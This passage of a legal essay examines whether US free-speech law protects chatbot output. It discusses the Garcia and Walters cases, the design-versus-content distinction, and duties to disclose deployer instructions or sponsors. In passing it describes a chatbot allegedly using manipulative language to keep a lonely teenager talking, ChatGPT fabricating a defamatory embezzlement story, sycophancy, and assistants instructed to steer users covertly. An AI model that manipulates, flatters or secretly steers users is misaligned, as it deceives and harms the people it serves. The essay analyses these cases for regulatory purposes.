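The parties in Garcia settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's order. The case therefore leaves open whether the Constitution protects what assistants tell people. It shows only that one judge let a case about a chatbot's design proceed without first settling that question.

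A Georgia court took a more conventional approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT made up a story that he had embezzled money. He lost, partly because he did not show that OpenAI was at fault and had no recoverable damages. Although the dispute was plainly about content, proving that the story was false was not enough to win.

### Is a chatbot's design separate from what it tells people?

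Garcia's case could continue because she complained about a product's design. If courts generally accept this approach, lawmakers could regulate addictive or deceptive design without meeting the strict tests for restricting speech. Critics think this would let governments control speech by treating it as design.

The best example for the design side is *A.M. v. Omegle.com*. Omegle paired strangers at random for online chats, and a woman sued because it had matched her with an adult abuser when she was a child. The court let her claims go ahead despite Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The alleged defect was in the matching, and it existed before the two exchanged a word. Dobson Santiago draws a similar line for chatbots and puts claims about missing age checks or safeguards on the design side.

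Lyons (2026) takes the other side in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that the harm alleged in Garcia "flows entirely from what the chatbot said", and that calling the chatbot badly designed doesn't change this. He compares the case to *Snyder v. Phelps*, in which the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a military funeral with hateful signs. The dead man's family had sued over their distress under a law that didn't mention any particular message, but the Court applied the First Amendment because the distress came from the message.

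Barthold adds that a book is a product too. He would accept a product liability claim if a book's binding exploded, but not one over the book's ideas. He also accepts that governments can regulate an AI company's data practices, security or energy use.

Keller, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, makes the same complaint about laws for online platforms, but also gives examples of real design rules, such as duties to protect users' privacy, let rival services connect, and offer an appeal when a platform removes a post. By contrast, she thinks the draft Kids Online Safety Act in the United States used the language of design to restrict lawful speech. When she asked ChatGPT how a platform could comply with it, the answer listed nine categories of content that children must not see. As people pointed out to her, a chatbot's reading of a bill is weak evidence of what it means. A federal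 appeals court provided stronger evidence when it found that a Californian law on "age-appropriate design" made companies act "as censors for the state".

One way to sort these examples is to ask whether an inspector could enforce the rule without reading the app's replies. She could check whether an app verifies ages, stores old conversations or accepts money to rank something first. Companion apps that reply when a user says goodbye are harder to sort, because the answer depends on how the rule is written. If the rule banned all messages after a goodbye, she could enforce it without reading them, since it would cover a weather forecast as well as a guilt appeal. If it banned only guilt appeals, she would have to read the messages and decide which were meant to make the user feel guilty.

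This test doesn't fully answer Lyons. A court could find that a company had no age check without reading any messages, but to decide whether the missing check caused a death, it would have to consider what the chatbot told the boy. The test is therefore better suited to rules that companies must follow in advance than to lawsuits over past harm. This is consistent with Lyons's view that content-neutral age checks have a reasonable chance of surviving in court.

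Some design choices fail the test because they can't be judged separately from the content they produce. Dobson Santiago grants that a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but a chatbot built to keep a lonely teenager talking through manipulative language is defective because of what it tells him. The same is true of sycophancy, which shows only in the model's words. A defender of the content view could fairly take this as support.

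### Would a duty to disclose intent be easier to defend?

An American state that wanted to protect users from assistants with hidden purposes could forbid certain kinds of persuasion, or it could allow persuasion but require deployers to disclose the instructions they gave the assistant.

A ban would be easy to defend only if it were limited to unprotected speech, such as the false advertising in (a). A law against assistants that try to change people's political opinions would be content-based, and it would also keep users from getting arguments they had asked for. The recipient in *Lamont* had a right to read propaganda, so it is hard to see why an assistant's user should have no right to read a case for cutting taxes.

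The state might avoid this by limiting the length and speed of replies. Such limits eliminated the AI's advantage over expert debaters in the British experiments, and they would apply whatever the assistant argued. But they would also cut short explanations of a diagnosis or a contract, so a court could find them far too broad.

A disclosure duty would leave every argument available. Lyons expects courts to apply the milder, intermediate test to many transparency and disclosure rules. Sunstein's treatment of deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images or recordings) offers some further support. He would classify a ban on them as content-neutral because it depends on how they were made, not on their message. A disclosure duty could similarly be content-neutral if it applied whenever a deployer had instructed an assistant to steer users towards a conclusion, whatever that conclusion was.

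Still, such a duty would make companies say something they would rather leave out, and the Supreme Court has often objected to compelling speech in this way. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. As Peters explains, the Court thought editors might avoid controversy if criticising someone obliged them to print a reply. The Court later ruled that California could not make an energy company include another group's material in its newsletter.

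An intent disclosure is different because it contains a fact about the company's own instructions, not an opponent's opinion. But it might discourage speech in the same way, since people who saw one in the British experiment wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Discouraging an insurer that hides its sponsorship is arguably the purpose of the law, but the same rule would be a real burden on the political speech of a small group that uses a chatbot to argue for its cause.

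The experimental results could help either side in court. The intent disclosure roughly halved persuasion, which would help a state justify requiring it. A company could reply that the notice made people discount accurate arguments, and cite the study in which false warnings of party bias had a similar effect. The state would have a stronger case if the notice quoted the instruction than if officials wrote a warning that the assistant might be manipulative.

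The duty would be easiest to defend if it covered only paid sponsors. Advertising has less protection than political speech, and "Alder pays for this recommendation" is short, factual and easy to check against a contract. This disclosure would help the user in (d) and, with slightly different wording, the one in (c). It wouldn't help someone whose assistant omits the exclusion because of its training, or a teenager whose chatbot has no sponsor.

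In Europe, a duty to name the assistant's sponsor would fit easily beside Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which already requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Adding the name would take only a few more words, but checking that the notice was complete would require access to the deployer's contracts and instructions.
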